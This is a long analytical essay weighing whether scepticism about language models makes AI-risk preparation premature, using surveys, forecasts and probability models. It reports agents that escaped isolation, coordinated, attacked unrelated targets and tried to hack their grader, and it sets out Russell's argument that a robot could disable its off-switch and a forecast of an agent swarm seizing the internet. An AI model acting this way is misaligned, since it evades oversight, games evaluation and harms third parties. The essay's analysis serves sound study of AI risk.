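A review of AI dangers, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), lists well-known people's estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe. LeCun's is the lowest, at under 0.01 per cent. Hinton's is 10 to 20 per cent and Bengio's is 20 per cent. According to the review, the estimates are only roughly comparable because some of these people mean extinction and others mean permanent loss of power.

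Doubts about language models can't explain an estimate as low as LeCun's, which puts the risk of catastrophe under 0.01 per cent. He said in 2025 that machines might match people in nearly all domains within a decade. If he gives that a 10 per cent chance, he would have to think that such machines, once they existed, had less than a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Most of his confidence must therefore come from his belief that people will build advanced AI safely.

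Marcus agrees with LeCun about scaling. Marcus (2025) wrote in Fortune that investors had spent about half a trillion dollars on the idea that more data and chips would be enough for AGI, which he had long thought unlikely to work. He also thinks extinction is unlikely. Yet on 9 September 2026 he called for a public boycott of generative AI. Marcus (2026), in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, accused the leading laboratories of doing something dangerous without the public's consent or a serious plan for reducing the risks. He was reacting partly to a post by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent.

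Marcus rejected that estimate, arguing that people are too spread out, too diverse and too resilient for machines to wipe them out. If machines tried to take over, people would fight back, and some would survive. This argument doesn't depend on the limits of language models, so it applies to a superintelligent machine too. The next day, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) wrote that it was not yet true that machines are superintelligent, "though presumably true eventually". He complained that he had never seen a convincing explanation of how a superintelligent machine with a motive to kill would manage to kill everybody.

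His argument has some force, because living on every continent protects people against a regional disaster and genetic diversity protects them against a single disease. But these are weaker defences against an opponent that can search for survivors and try again. Resilience also doesn't rule out an existential catastrophe that leaves people alive but permanently without control of their future. Marcus seems to allow for this when he writes that "my p(doom) is low; my p(dystopia) is high", where p(doom) means the probability of doom.

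Marcus listed dangers he considered real: pathogens designed with AI, wars started or made worse by AI disinformation, and hacks that destroy critical infrastructure. LeCun thinks language models can't threaten humanity, partly because they understand the world poorly. Marcus thinks similar weaknesses make them dangerous, because people are giving unreliable machines more and more power. He wants developers to stop building, or at least deploying, AI that nobody can trust, and to keep it off the internet until they can make it reliable.

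Marcus would prefer a return to deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. He pointed out that no search engine has ever hacked a website on its own. A deterministic program can still be unsafe, since it can make the same mistake every time, but his larger point, that a machine can do great harm without matching people at everything, doesn't depend on determinism. His examples mostly fall short of extinction, so they don't refute the premise that only human-level AI can cause an existential catastrophe. But someone can accept that premise and still want a pause now.

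Marcus objects to warnings of extinction because he believes they have made AI companies richer, not because they are early. In his view, investors respond to each warning by putting in billions more. In *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, an earlier post about Yudkowsky's book, he advised, "Don't panic. Don't dismiss."

### Narayanan and Kapoor on slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but which people still regard as tools. They contrasted this view with the common picture of AI as something like a separate species that might become superintelligent. They meant "normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and advice on how to treat it.

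Their argument depends on the steps between an invention and its effects. In slides about the essay, Narayanan distinguishes them as follows:

1. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model.
2. Companies turn it into products, such as a code editor with AI built in.
3. Individuals start using the products, for example to make simple apps.
4. People and organisations change how they work to take full advantage of them.

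Narayanan emphasises the large gap between models and products, and notes that tests of a model don't show whether a product built on it is useful. A model might pass a bar exam years before law firms can rely on it. In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that no level of ability will lead to sudden effects.

This argument does not depend on language models falling short of general intelligence. If one reached human level next year, Narayanan and Kapoor would still expect its effects to spread slowly, leaving more time to prepare after the invention. LeCun's argument instead implies that the invention itself is further away. Narayanan and Kapoor also believe that people can keep control of AI without a technical breakthrough. One of the four questions in Narayanan's outline is how prepared society is for catastrophic risks, which would make little sense to ask if they thought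 preparation should wait.

A critical reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that gradual effects aren't enough to conclude that AI resembles earlier technologies, because the effects may be gradual only at first. The objection is fair, and slow adoption is also a better reason for calm about jobs than about rogue AI. A hospital has to retrain its staff before AI changes how it treats patients, but the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 didn't need institutions like hospitals to adopt them first. Slow adoption would still limit how many important systems a rogue AI could control from the start, so it reduces the danger but doesn't remove it.

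### Byrnes on a brain-like design

Steven Byrnes doubts that language models will reach human level, and this makes him more worried. He expects human-level AI to come from a different design that learns roughly as a brain does. Language models acquire much of their behaviour by imitating human writing, whereas a brain-like system would learn much more from rewards. Byrnes fears it would pursue its goals ruthlessly, without caring what happened to people.

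In a forum comment, Byrnes named three arguments for expecting ruthless AI, two about competition and one about training, and judged that all three point in the right direction. He takes seriously the possibility of a new design going quickly from unimpressive to far beyond human ability. He says most other safety researchers consider this extremely unlikely or think events have already disproved it.

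If he is right, the weakness of language models is bad news, because companies have spent years learning to control chatbots and much of that experience might not apply to a machine with different motives. They might also get little warning, since a design that nobody is selling yet can improve without attracting much attention. His forecast is no better tested than LeCun's, though. Both describe machines that nobody has built, and they reach opposite conclusions about how easily people could control them.

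In another exchange, someone told Byrnes that AI progress might stall for 30 years, because earlier slumps in the field had been long. Byrnes agreed that continued progress wasn't guaranteed, but said people shouldn't need a guarantee before deciding to prepare.

### Surveys of AI researchers

These examples show only that researchers can doubt language models without thinking that worry is premature. They don't show how many do, or whether doubts about scaling usually lower their estimates of the risk. Surveys provide some evidence on this.

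The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a professional society, surveyed its members and colleagues for a report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 people who responded, about two thirds worked mainly at universities, 19 per cent did research for companies, and a fifth were students. Seventy-six per cent said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. According to The Decoder, the panel behind the report also criticised current systems for poor long-term planning and for being unable to learn continuously, much as LeCun and Sutton do.

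The 76 per cent may not refer to all 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Just over 55 per cent chose reasoning, and 31 per cent chose AI that acts through a physical body. If the share who chose AGI was also 31 per cent, the 76 per cent would represent about 112 people. People with strong opinions about AGI may also have been more likely to choose that topic. The answers predate the mathematical results of 2026.

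Even at face value, the result supports only the first premise of the architecture version. The question was about scaling up current approaches in general, not just language models. A respondent could answer "very unlikely" and still expect someone to add the missing part within five years. Among those who answered the questions on reasoning, 62 per cent thought that human-level reasoning would require at least half of the techniques to be symbolic, which is close to Marcus's view. But symbolic techniques already exist. According to the report's chapter on physical AI, researchers may have some or most of the building blocks for machines with human-level performance, and there seem to be "no intrinsic obstacles" to building them.

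The best-known figures on extinction come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes one of its questions, on the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" from future advances in AI. The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high probabilities. According to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

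*The AI Risk Spectrum* reports a mean estimate of 14.4 per cent for the chance of extinction within 100 years. This is only slightly below the mean for the question without a deadline, which suggests that respondents expected most of the danger to come within a century. We can't tell from these means whether they expected it in 10 years or 90.

The 2023 survey is still the usual point of comparison. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) asked 241 language models the same question and compared their answers with the researchers'. The models learned from what people had written about the subject, so their answers are not independent evidence of the risk.

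Answers to such questions can change greatly with the wording and the audience. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* describes another survey from 2023, in which people gave a median of 5 per cent for human extinction by 2100 when asked for a percentage. When people were asked for a "1 in X" chance and given examples of other unlikely events, the answer was about 750,000 times lower, or roughly 1 in 15 million. The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5 per cent to a question adapted from Grace's, but people who attend such an event are probably more worried than most.

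We can still use the two surveys of researchers to test a strong version of the claim that doubts about scaling lead to calm. Suppose the same people had answered both, with 76 per cent doubting that scaling would produce AGI and 37.8 per cent giving at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. The two figures add up to 113.8 per cent, so at least 13.8 per cent would have to hold both views. With the higher figure of 51.4 per cent, the minimum is 27.4 per cent. The surveys reached different people at different times, so this is only an illustration. It suggests that the combination is fairly common, but doubters might still give lower estimates on average. Checking that requires asking the same people both questions.

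### Why sceptical and concerned forecasters disagree

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, and asked them to explain their estimates of the risk. The concerned group were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting competitions. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, but hardly anyone changed sides.

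Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, reported these median forecasts:

| Forecast | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| AI displaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| A very bad outcome from AI before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| A very bad outcome between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
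| A very bad outcome between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| A very bad outcome within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

"Powerful AI" meant AI that outperforms people at mental work in more than 95 per cent of economically important fields. A "very bad outcome" included extinction, the death of half the population and a large fall in human well-being. The figures for separate periods don't add up to the total because each is a median.

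The sceptics were slightly more confident than the concerned group that powerful AI would arrive this century (medians of 90 and 88 per cent), so doubt about its arrival explains none of the gap between their risk estimates. If an existential catastrophe requires powerful AI, the concerned group's medians imply a risk of about 23 per cent once it exists (20/88). The sceptics' medians imply about 0.13 per cent (0.12/90), barely above their overall estimate of 0.12 per cent.

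The two groups differed much more over the timing of AI far beyond the human level. The sceptics thought people would remain in charge for about 400 years longer than the concerned group did, and three of the 11 sceptics answered "never". One said in a call that his view would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. The groups were also closer on the chance of very bad outcomes over a longer period. For the period to 2100, the concerned group's estimate was nearly five times the sceptics', but for the next 1,000 years the estimates were 40 and 30 per cent. This looks a lot like the timeline version of the argument. But the estimates for the longer period cover a broad set of harms, so they don't show that the two groups would agree about extinction.

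Rosenberg and colleagues call timelines "an important driver of disagreement" but don't calculate how much of the disagreement timelines caused. They also attribute it to differing views on how likely AI is to develop goals that lead to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

Another number in the study, 5 per cent, is how much the answer to a single question was expected to narrow the disagreement, not the share due to timelines. The question was whether METR, a group that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of participants, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Of the questions they tried, this was the best for bringing the two sides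 together by 2030.

Doubts about current designs did influence the sceptics' views. They argued that AI capable of causing extinction would need fundamental breakthroughs, and that learning from text would bring limited gains. Two said in interviews that they would revise their views on AI progress if AI could learn from sensory data much as people do. LeCun wants to build almost exactly this kind of AI. Many sceptics also thought that AI would need much better robots to gain power in the physical world.

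But people in the concerned group had doubts about scaling too. One wrote that more computation alone would not make existing models superintelligent, but that clever combinations of existing methods probably would if computation also kept growing. That participant and many of the sceptics agreed on the first premise of the architecture version but disagreed about the second, that no other route is near.

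The participants also expected that progress in AI's abilities would do little to reduce their disagreement. For a question about AI solving new mathematical problems, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would slightly widen the disagreement between a typical pair. They based this on forecasts that participants had spent about 10 minutes on. If the calculation was right, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis could weaken the case that language models have a limit without changing many minds about extinction.

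The study involved only 22 people, chosen because they disagreed strongly, and its forecasts are now more than three years old. Newer work has covered some of the same topics. In a report on an earlier tournament, held in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute checked 38 short-term questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both groups underestimated progress in AI.

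By 2026, superforecasters no longer expected slower AI progress than experts did on at least one measure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked when AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster expected this by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037. If superforecasters still put the risk of catastrophe as low as the sceptics did in 2023, it can't be because they expect slow progress in software. They may still expect robots, or AI far beyond the human level, to take much longer.

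Forecasters who gave low estimates also didn't always think worry was premature. Many of the sceptics considered their own estimates worryingly high. One said that governments should respond to a 1 per cent chance of AI killing 60 per cent of humanity as they would to a 25 per cent chance, because both were far too high.

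## Is the new argument as strong as the old one?

Doubts about language models lower the chance of human-level AI, but how far they lower it depends on what else might succeed. Take some future year, such as 2045. Let q be the probability that systems built on language models reach human level by then, and let r be the probability that another route does so if they do not. The probability P that human-level AI arrives by that year, by any route, is

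P = q + (1 − q)r.

The first term covers the cases in which language models succeed. They fail with probability 1 − q, and another route then succeeds with probability r. The values below are only illustrative, since nobody has measured q or r.

| Chance for language models (q) | Chance for another route if they fail (r) | Chance of human-level AI (P) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.70 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
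| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.525 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Suppose someone gives language models an even chance, then reads LeCun and decides they have none. If r is 0.4, P falls from 0.70 to 0.40, and a 40 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2045 is still worth thinking about. If r is 0.05, the same change of mind cuts P from 0.525 to 0.05. P can never be lower than r, so LeCun's case against language models makes worry premature only for someone who also thinks the other routes are unlikely to succeed in time.

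His own remarks about those routes don't show whether his r for 2045 is closer to 0.05 or 0.4. Asia Business Daily's *Professor Yann LeCun* reports him telling a symposium in Seoul that existing language models would be obsolete within five years, which suggests that something better is fairly close. But when someone at an Indian summit in February 2026 asked whether superintelligence would arrive soon, he answered "Possibly not in mine", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (2026). He was 65 and apparently meant his lifetime. The two remarks are compatible, because a new design could replace language models without reaching human level, and superintelligence is a higher standard still.

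### How q and r affect each other

Evidence that changes q can also change r, and this might help the sceptics. If language models fail, it may be because human-level intelligence is harder to build than people thought, in which case other designs will probably fail too.

For example, suppose intelligence is equally likely to be hard or easy to build. If it is hard, language models have a 10 per cent chance of reaching human level by 2045, and if they fail, other routes have a 5 per cent chance. If it is easy, those chances are 90 and 60 per cent. Language models are therefore nine times as likely to fail if intelligence is hard, so their failure raises the probability that it is hard from 50 to 90 per cent. That makes r about 10 per cent (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.6), compared with about 33 per cent if the two cases were still equally likely.

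This is a good argument for calm, but LeCun can't easily use it. He expects language models to fail because of their design, and he thinks he knows a better one. If he is right about the cause, their failure would be little evidence of how hard his own design will be to build. It might even raise r, since companies would have a reason to move money and researchers to other approaches, and language models below human level can still speed up the research.

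### What the architecture version gives up

People who held the timeline version estimated P directly, so their conclusion didn't depend on which design would succeed. LeCun's technical arguments address only q. He needs a separate argument that r is low, and he has offered much less evidence for that.

The architecture version is also easier to overturn. A single counterexample would refute the claim that no system of a certain kind can reach human level. A convincing result from a different kind of system would not refute that claim, but it would remove the reassurance. The timeline version could also fail suddenly, as it did for Bengio after he used ChatGPT. But a very long estimate leaves a wide margin for error, while someone who is wrong about language models may have only a few years.

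The estimate should also reflect how confident a reader is in the argument. Suppose a reader is 90 per cent sure that language models cannot reach human level, and thinks that if this is wrong, they have an even chance of doing so by 2045. That reader's q is 0.05. Someone who was 90 per cent sure that human-level AI was centuries away, and otherwise gave it an even chance of arriving by 2045, would also put the overall chance at 5 per cent. But the architecture version can be wrong in two ways, because either language models or one of the other routes could reach human level by then. If q and r are both 0.05, P is almost 0.10.

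LeCun's newer version has the advantage of naming particular weaknesses, such as uncorrected errors and poor planning, which researchers can measure and developers can try to fix. Ng's figure of hundreds of years was mostly an impression, and nobody could have tested it in 2015. LeCun's argument is therefore more useful for understanding AI, even though it covers less of the danger.

### Which safety work depends on the design

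The architecture version keeps the older argument's point about tractability, that people who don't know what human-level AI will look like may waste effort on the wrong machine. LeCun made this point in 2019, before ChatGPT existed, in a Facebook exchange preserved in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He said that until there was "a hint of a beginning of a design", the participants were "arguing about the sex of angels". Bengio thought dangerous machines were probably not near, but replied that it was "not too early to start thinking about these issues".

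Some people much more worried than LeCun have accepted the point about the past. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, now wants AI companies to slow down. But he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. He compared studying their alignment (whether they pursue the goals people intend) to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are different, and calls them an "almost endless gold mine of insight".

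Whether he is right depends partly on q. If the first human-level AI is built on a language model, today's models are closely related to it, and research on them is worthwhile. If it comes from LeCun's design or Sutton's, today's models may again be too different from it for that research to help much.

But some research applies to both. The 2019 exchange was about an argument of Russell's that doesn't involve language models. Imagine a robot whose only reward, worth 1, comes from fetching coffee, and a person who may switch it off first with probability s. If the robot leaves the person alone, its expected reward is 1 − s. If it first presses a button that disables the person, its expected reward is 1. Pressing the button is therefore the better choice whenever s is above zero. The robot doesn't need a survival instinct to make this choice, only an objective that it can't achieve once it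 is switched off.

LeCun answered that engineers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out safeguards. They can add a penalty g for harming anyone, so that pressing the button is worth 1 − g, and the robot will leave the person alone if g is greater than s. This solves the problem for every harm the engineers have thought of. Richard Mallah, another participant, objected that there are too many harms to add a penalty for each. LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell replied that by maximising clicks, Facebook had given a powerful system the wrong objective, which LeCun had said only stupid people would do.

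LeCun was right that Facebook could correct its mistake. It is also plausible, as he claimed more broadly, that engineers can adjust a machine's objectives more directly than laws adjust people's. But the dispute applies to his own design at least as well as to a chatbot, since his agent searches for the actions with the lowest total cost. People were able to debate the issue three years before he published that design.

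Some kinds of safety work would carry over to a new design better than others. The judgements below apply if the new system is an agent built around a world model, as in LeCun's plan.

| Work being done on language models | How much would carry over | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests | Little | The new agent would get its goals from costs and guardrails, not mainly from imitating text |
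| Reading a model's written reasoning | Little | The agent would plan with lists of numbers, not sentences |
| Finding out what the numbers inside a network represent | Some | Most of the new system would still be neural networks, but with different contents |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | Most | A test looks at what a system can do, however it works |
| Secure sandboxes | Nearly all | Any program that acts on its own needs limits |
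| Inspection, incident reporting and international agreements | Nearly all | Inspectors and diplomats need access and trust more than a particular design |

Work that helps only with language models is useful only if human-level AI comes from them. They account for q/P of the cases in which human-level AI arrives. If q is 0.2 and r is 0.4, P is 0.52 and that share is 38 per cent. If q falls to 0.02 and r stays the same, the share drops to about 5 per cent. A person who agrees with LeCun should therefore move effort from the top of the table to the bottom rather than wait, provided r is high enough for the subject to matter at all.

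Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, conceded that it was hard for governments to design good policies while nobody knew what form AI's effects would take. Safety advocates, including his own company, therefore concentrated on measures that would let governments react later, such as requiring companies to be open about their systems, controlling exports of chips and collecting data on jobs. He thought these measures were not enough. Most of them would still be useful if language models failed to reach general intelligence, although export controls would do less to slow a design that needed few advanced chips.

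### Who has to supply the evidence

Both sides often say the burden of proof lies with the other. Sceptics argue from experience. Angelo (2026) quotes LeCun saying that there is "nothing qualitatively different" between AI and earlier technological revolutions. People have feared many new technologies, and none has wiped out humanity. It is therefore reasonable to ask anyone who claims that the next one might to explain why it is different, especially if they also want expensive rules.

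False alarms also do harm. Michael I. Jordan, a machine-learning researcher and emeritus professor at Berkeley, told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that "superintelligence" is a science-fiction term. He doesn't mind people discussing it, but thinks it is very harmful for technology and for young people when it dominates the conversation. LeCun told Forlini that warnings from AI executives had frightened the public and were terrible marketing. Forlini also cited a report that some staff at AI companies and at Britain's AI Security Institute had sought counselling or taken time off because they feared their work might cause serious harm. LeCun attributes such distress to paranoia, though the staff would be just as distressed if their fears were justified.

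Delay could also lead to deaths. Amodei wrote that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman, the head of OpenAI, argues that the benefits of AI justify accepting some harm. If slower development postpones a cure by a year, people whom the cure would have saved will die that year, whether or not the danger was real.

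Critics of the premature-worry argument reply that preparing too early would waste money and perhaps some years of progress, whereas failing to prepare in time might leave no second chance. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), the campaigner Andrea Miotti urged governments not to wait for another warning shot. In the 2019 exchange, Bengio suggested that LeCun might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of getting advanced AI's values right, while Russell was not. A 0.1 per cent chance of losing all 8 billion people amounts to an average of 8 million deaths.

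Multiplying a small chance by an enormous loss can justify almost anything, so the cost and effect of the proposed measure matter too. Let L be the loss from a catastrophe, and let d be the amount by which a measure lowers the chance of one if human-level AI arrives. Ignoring any other benefits, the measure is worth its cost C if

P × d × L > C.

Suppose d is one percentage point and L is $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output. If P is 0.40, the measure is worth up to $400 billion. If P is 0.05, it is worth up to $50 billion. A research programme that costs a few billion dollars would be worth its cost in both cases, while a rule that costs the world economy $100 billion would be worth it only in the first. Counting extinction as worse than one lost year of output would raise both figures. A sceptic can fairly object that nobody knows d, and that it could be zero, or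 negative if a badly written rule drove research to less careful places.

This suggests that the burden of proof should depend on what each person wants others to do. Someone who calls for a ban on superintelligence needs good evidence that it may come soon, that it would be dangerous and that a ban would work. Someone who advises against all preparation needs good evidence that P is very small, because otherwise cheap measures are worthwhile. LeCun's arguments about language models don't provide that evidence without a further argument about r. In 2015 most researchers shared Ng's expectation of a long wait, but researchers now disagree with each other, so neither long nor short estimates can serve as the default.

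Both sides should also look for evidence in a way that could prove them wrong. An article in Lawfare quotes Amodei's requirement that the search for danger "could also turn up evidence of a lack of danger". By the same standard, sceptics need to say in advance what result would make them start preparing.

### Agents that escaped below human level

The comparison so far has assumed that only human-level AI can cause a catastrophe. Several incidents in 2026 cast doubt on that assumption. The most serious was the Hugging Face break-in in July. About 700 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had found a way to communicate and work together, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). Amodei wrote that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task without being asked to, and tried to hack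 the system that graded them. He added that similar but less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including his own.

LeCun replied that the agents had obeyed and that the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". His account and Amodei's can both be right, although they seem to contradict each other. If the agents' task was to earn a high score, attacking the grader served that task, even though nobody had asked for an attack.

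Others share much of LeCun's diagnosis. Forlini reported that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, blamed OpenAI's management and that an OpenAI safety researcher criticised the laboratories' understanding of computer security. *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (Higgins, 2026) argued that OpenAI had not properly restricted the agents, which had followed a logical path to an outside server, and that journalists had been too quick to repeat the industry's stories about powerful machines. *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (Marcus, 2026) quotes with approval the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who objected to Patel's description of the agents as a series of secret civilisations. But Seth also wrote that the agents had done "unexpectedly bad things" and that developers needed to massively improve their tests and sandboxes.

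The incident doesn't show that the agents wanted to dominate anyone, so it doesn't refute LeCun's claim that intelligence doesn't bring such a desire. But it weakens his claim about engineers. In 2019 he compared an AI without safeguards to a car without brakes and asked, "why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?" By his own account, one of the world's leading AI companies has now built very poor safeguards, and many laboratories lack a basic understanding of security. He can answer that early jets lost their wings and engineers learned from it. It is reasonable to hope for the same after accidents as small as this one, which hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage.

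A better sandbox is also harder to build for many agents than for one. If each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a leak, and the chances are independent, a group of 700 has about an even chance of finding one. If the agents can communicate, one agent's discovery may be enough for all of them to use the leak.

The agents didn't have to be brilliant either. Sabin (2026) argues in *Rogue AI agents expose internet's frail foundation* that AI agents can overwhelm the internet's defences just by using existing human methods much faster. Bengio made a related point in 2019, when he said that a careless or power-hungry person could do great harm with AI that was not superintelligent.

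None of this refutes the premise as it applies to existential catastrophe, because a break-in at one company is very far from the end of humanity. Amodei thinks a more capable swarm with similar goals could cause catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His forecast is untested, and although such an attack would be a disaster on a new scale, humanity would survive it.

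The incidents do make the exact threshold matter less. Suppose q is zero for human-level AI, as LeCun believes, and r is 0.05. If there is also a 10 per cent chance that systems built on language models become dangerous enough for a catastrophe without reaching human level, the chance that some dangerous system arrives is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05, or about 15 per cent. LeCun would have to show that dangerous systems below human level are unlikely, and his evidence about household robots and self-driving cars isn't very relevant to that. He can't settle the matter by saying that the incidents were preventable, because that would mean people had useful safety work to do before human-level AI existed and some of them failed to do it.

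### What each version implies for slowing AI down

By late 2026 the dispute had become a question of policy. Amodei's September essay proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies and governments in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that those governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. His follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), listed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building its own successors), and a controlled pace for the most advanced systems. He rejected a pause as neither feasible nor desirable. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry 2026) reported a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

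Others wanted more. Miotti called on governments to prohibit superintelligence, and at the United Nations in September several world leaders called for pacing and coordination. In Aguirre (2026), *Statement*, the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, welcomed the leaders' words but asked for practical solutions.

If human-level AI were centuries away, as Ng suggested in 2015, fear of it would justify almost none of these measures. Inspectors would have nothing relevant to inspect, and any treaty would probably lapse long before anyone needed it. If it were a few decades away, as LeCun once estimated, limits on speed would be too early, but training inspectors and starting negotiations might already make sense. In either case, the rules could still be worthwhile for ordinary reasons, such as preventing break-ins.

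The architecture version has the clearest implications for whether to slow the development of language models. If these systems can't reach human level, slowing them down sacrifices benefits and does little to prevent a takeover by human-level AI. Researchers would spend the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain studying the wrong systems. LeCun's opposition to slowing down is consistent with this, provided that language models don't help researchers find the right design sooner.

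But the same reasoning is no objection to rules that apply only when a system shows a dangerous ability. *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 proposal by Alaga and Schuett, suggests that developers test their most advanced models for such abilities and pause when a model fails. A ban on full recursive self-improvement works in a similar way. If LeCun is right that language models have narrow limits, most of them will pass, and the rule will rarely delay anyone. Developers would still have to run the tests, and some harmless models would fail by mistake. People who are worried should find such a rule valuable, and it should seem a small burden even to those who are confident in the architecture version.

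LeCun might still object for reasons unrelated to architecture. At a Paris technology fair in June 2026, he accused companies like Anthropic of "basically lobbying to essentially make open source illegal", according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. He compared language models to the printing press, which the Catholic Church and the Ottoman Empire had tried to resist. TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026) reports that he also condemned American restrictions on foreigners' use of two Anthropic models, saying "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no". Testing rules could burden people who share models freely, because a developer can't take back a model that others have downloaded. This is a serious concern about freedom and competition, and it would remain even if language models reached human level.

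LeCun's comparison with jets allows for some regulation. In Seoul he assumed proper safety standards, and governments don't leave such standards entirely to the companies that build jets. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team before resigning, wanted laboratories to run like nuclear plants. A nuclear operator has to satisfy a regulator before starting a reactor. Outside evaluators and minimum standards for sandboxes would be a much milder form of regulation, and they would address the faults that LeCun blamed for the Hugging Face incident.

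The architecture version also implies that rules written for language models may miss the danger, since it would come from a new design. Its defenders rarely mention this. The article in Lawfare warns that the definitions of AI in proposed laws may not fit later systems, and notes that Amodei wants lighter rules for small companies that are not working at the frontier. If LeCun is right about where human-level AI will come from, his own start-up, AMI Labs, is closer to the relevant frontier than Anthropic is. A law that exempted small developers, or covered only models trained on text, could send inspectors to the companies he considers harmless but not to AMI Labs.
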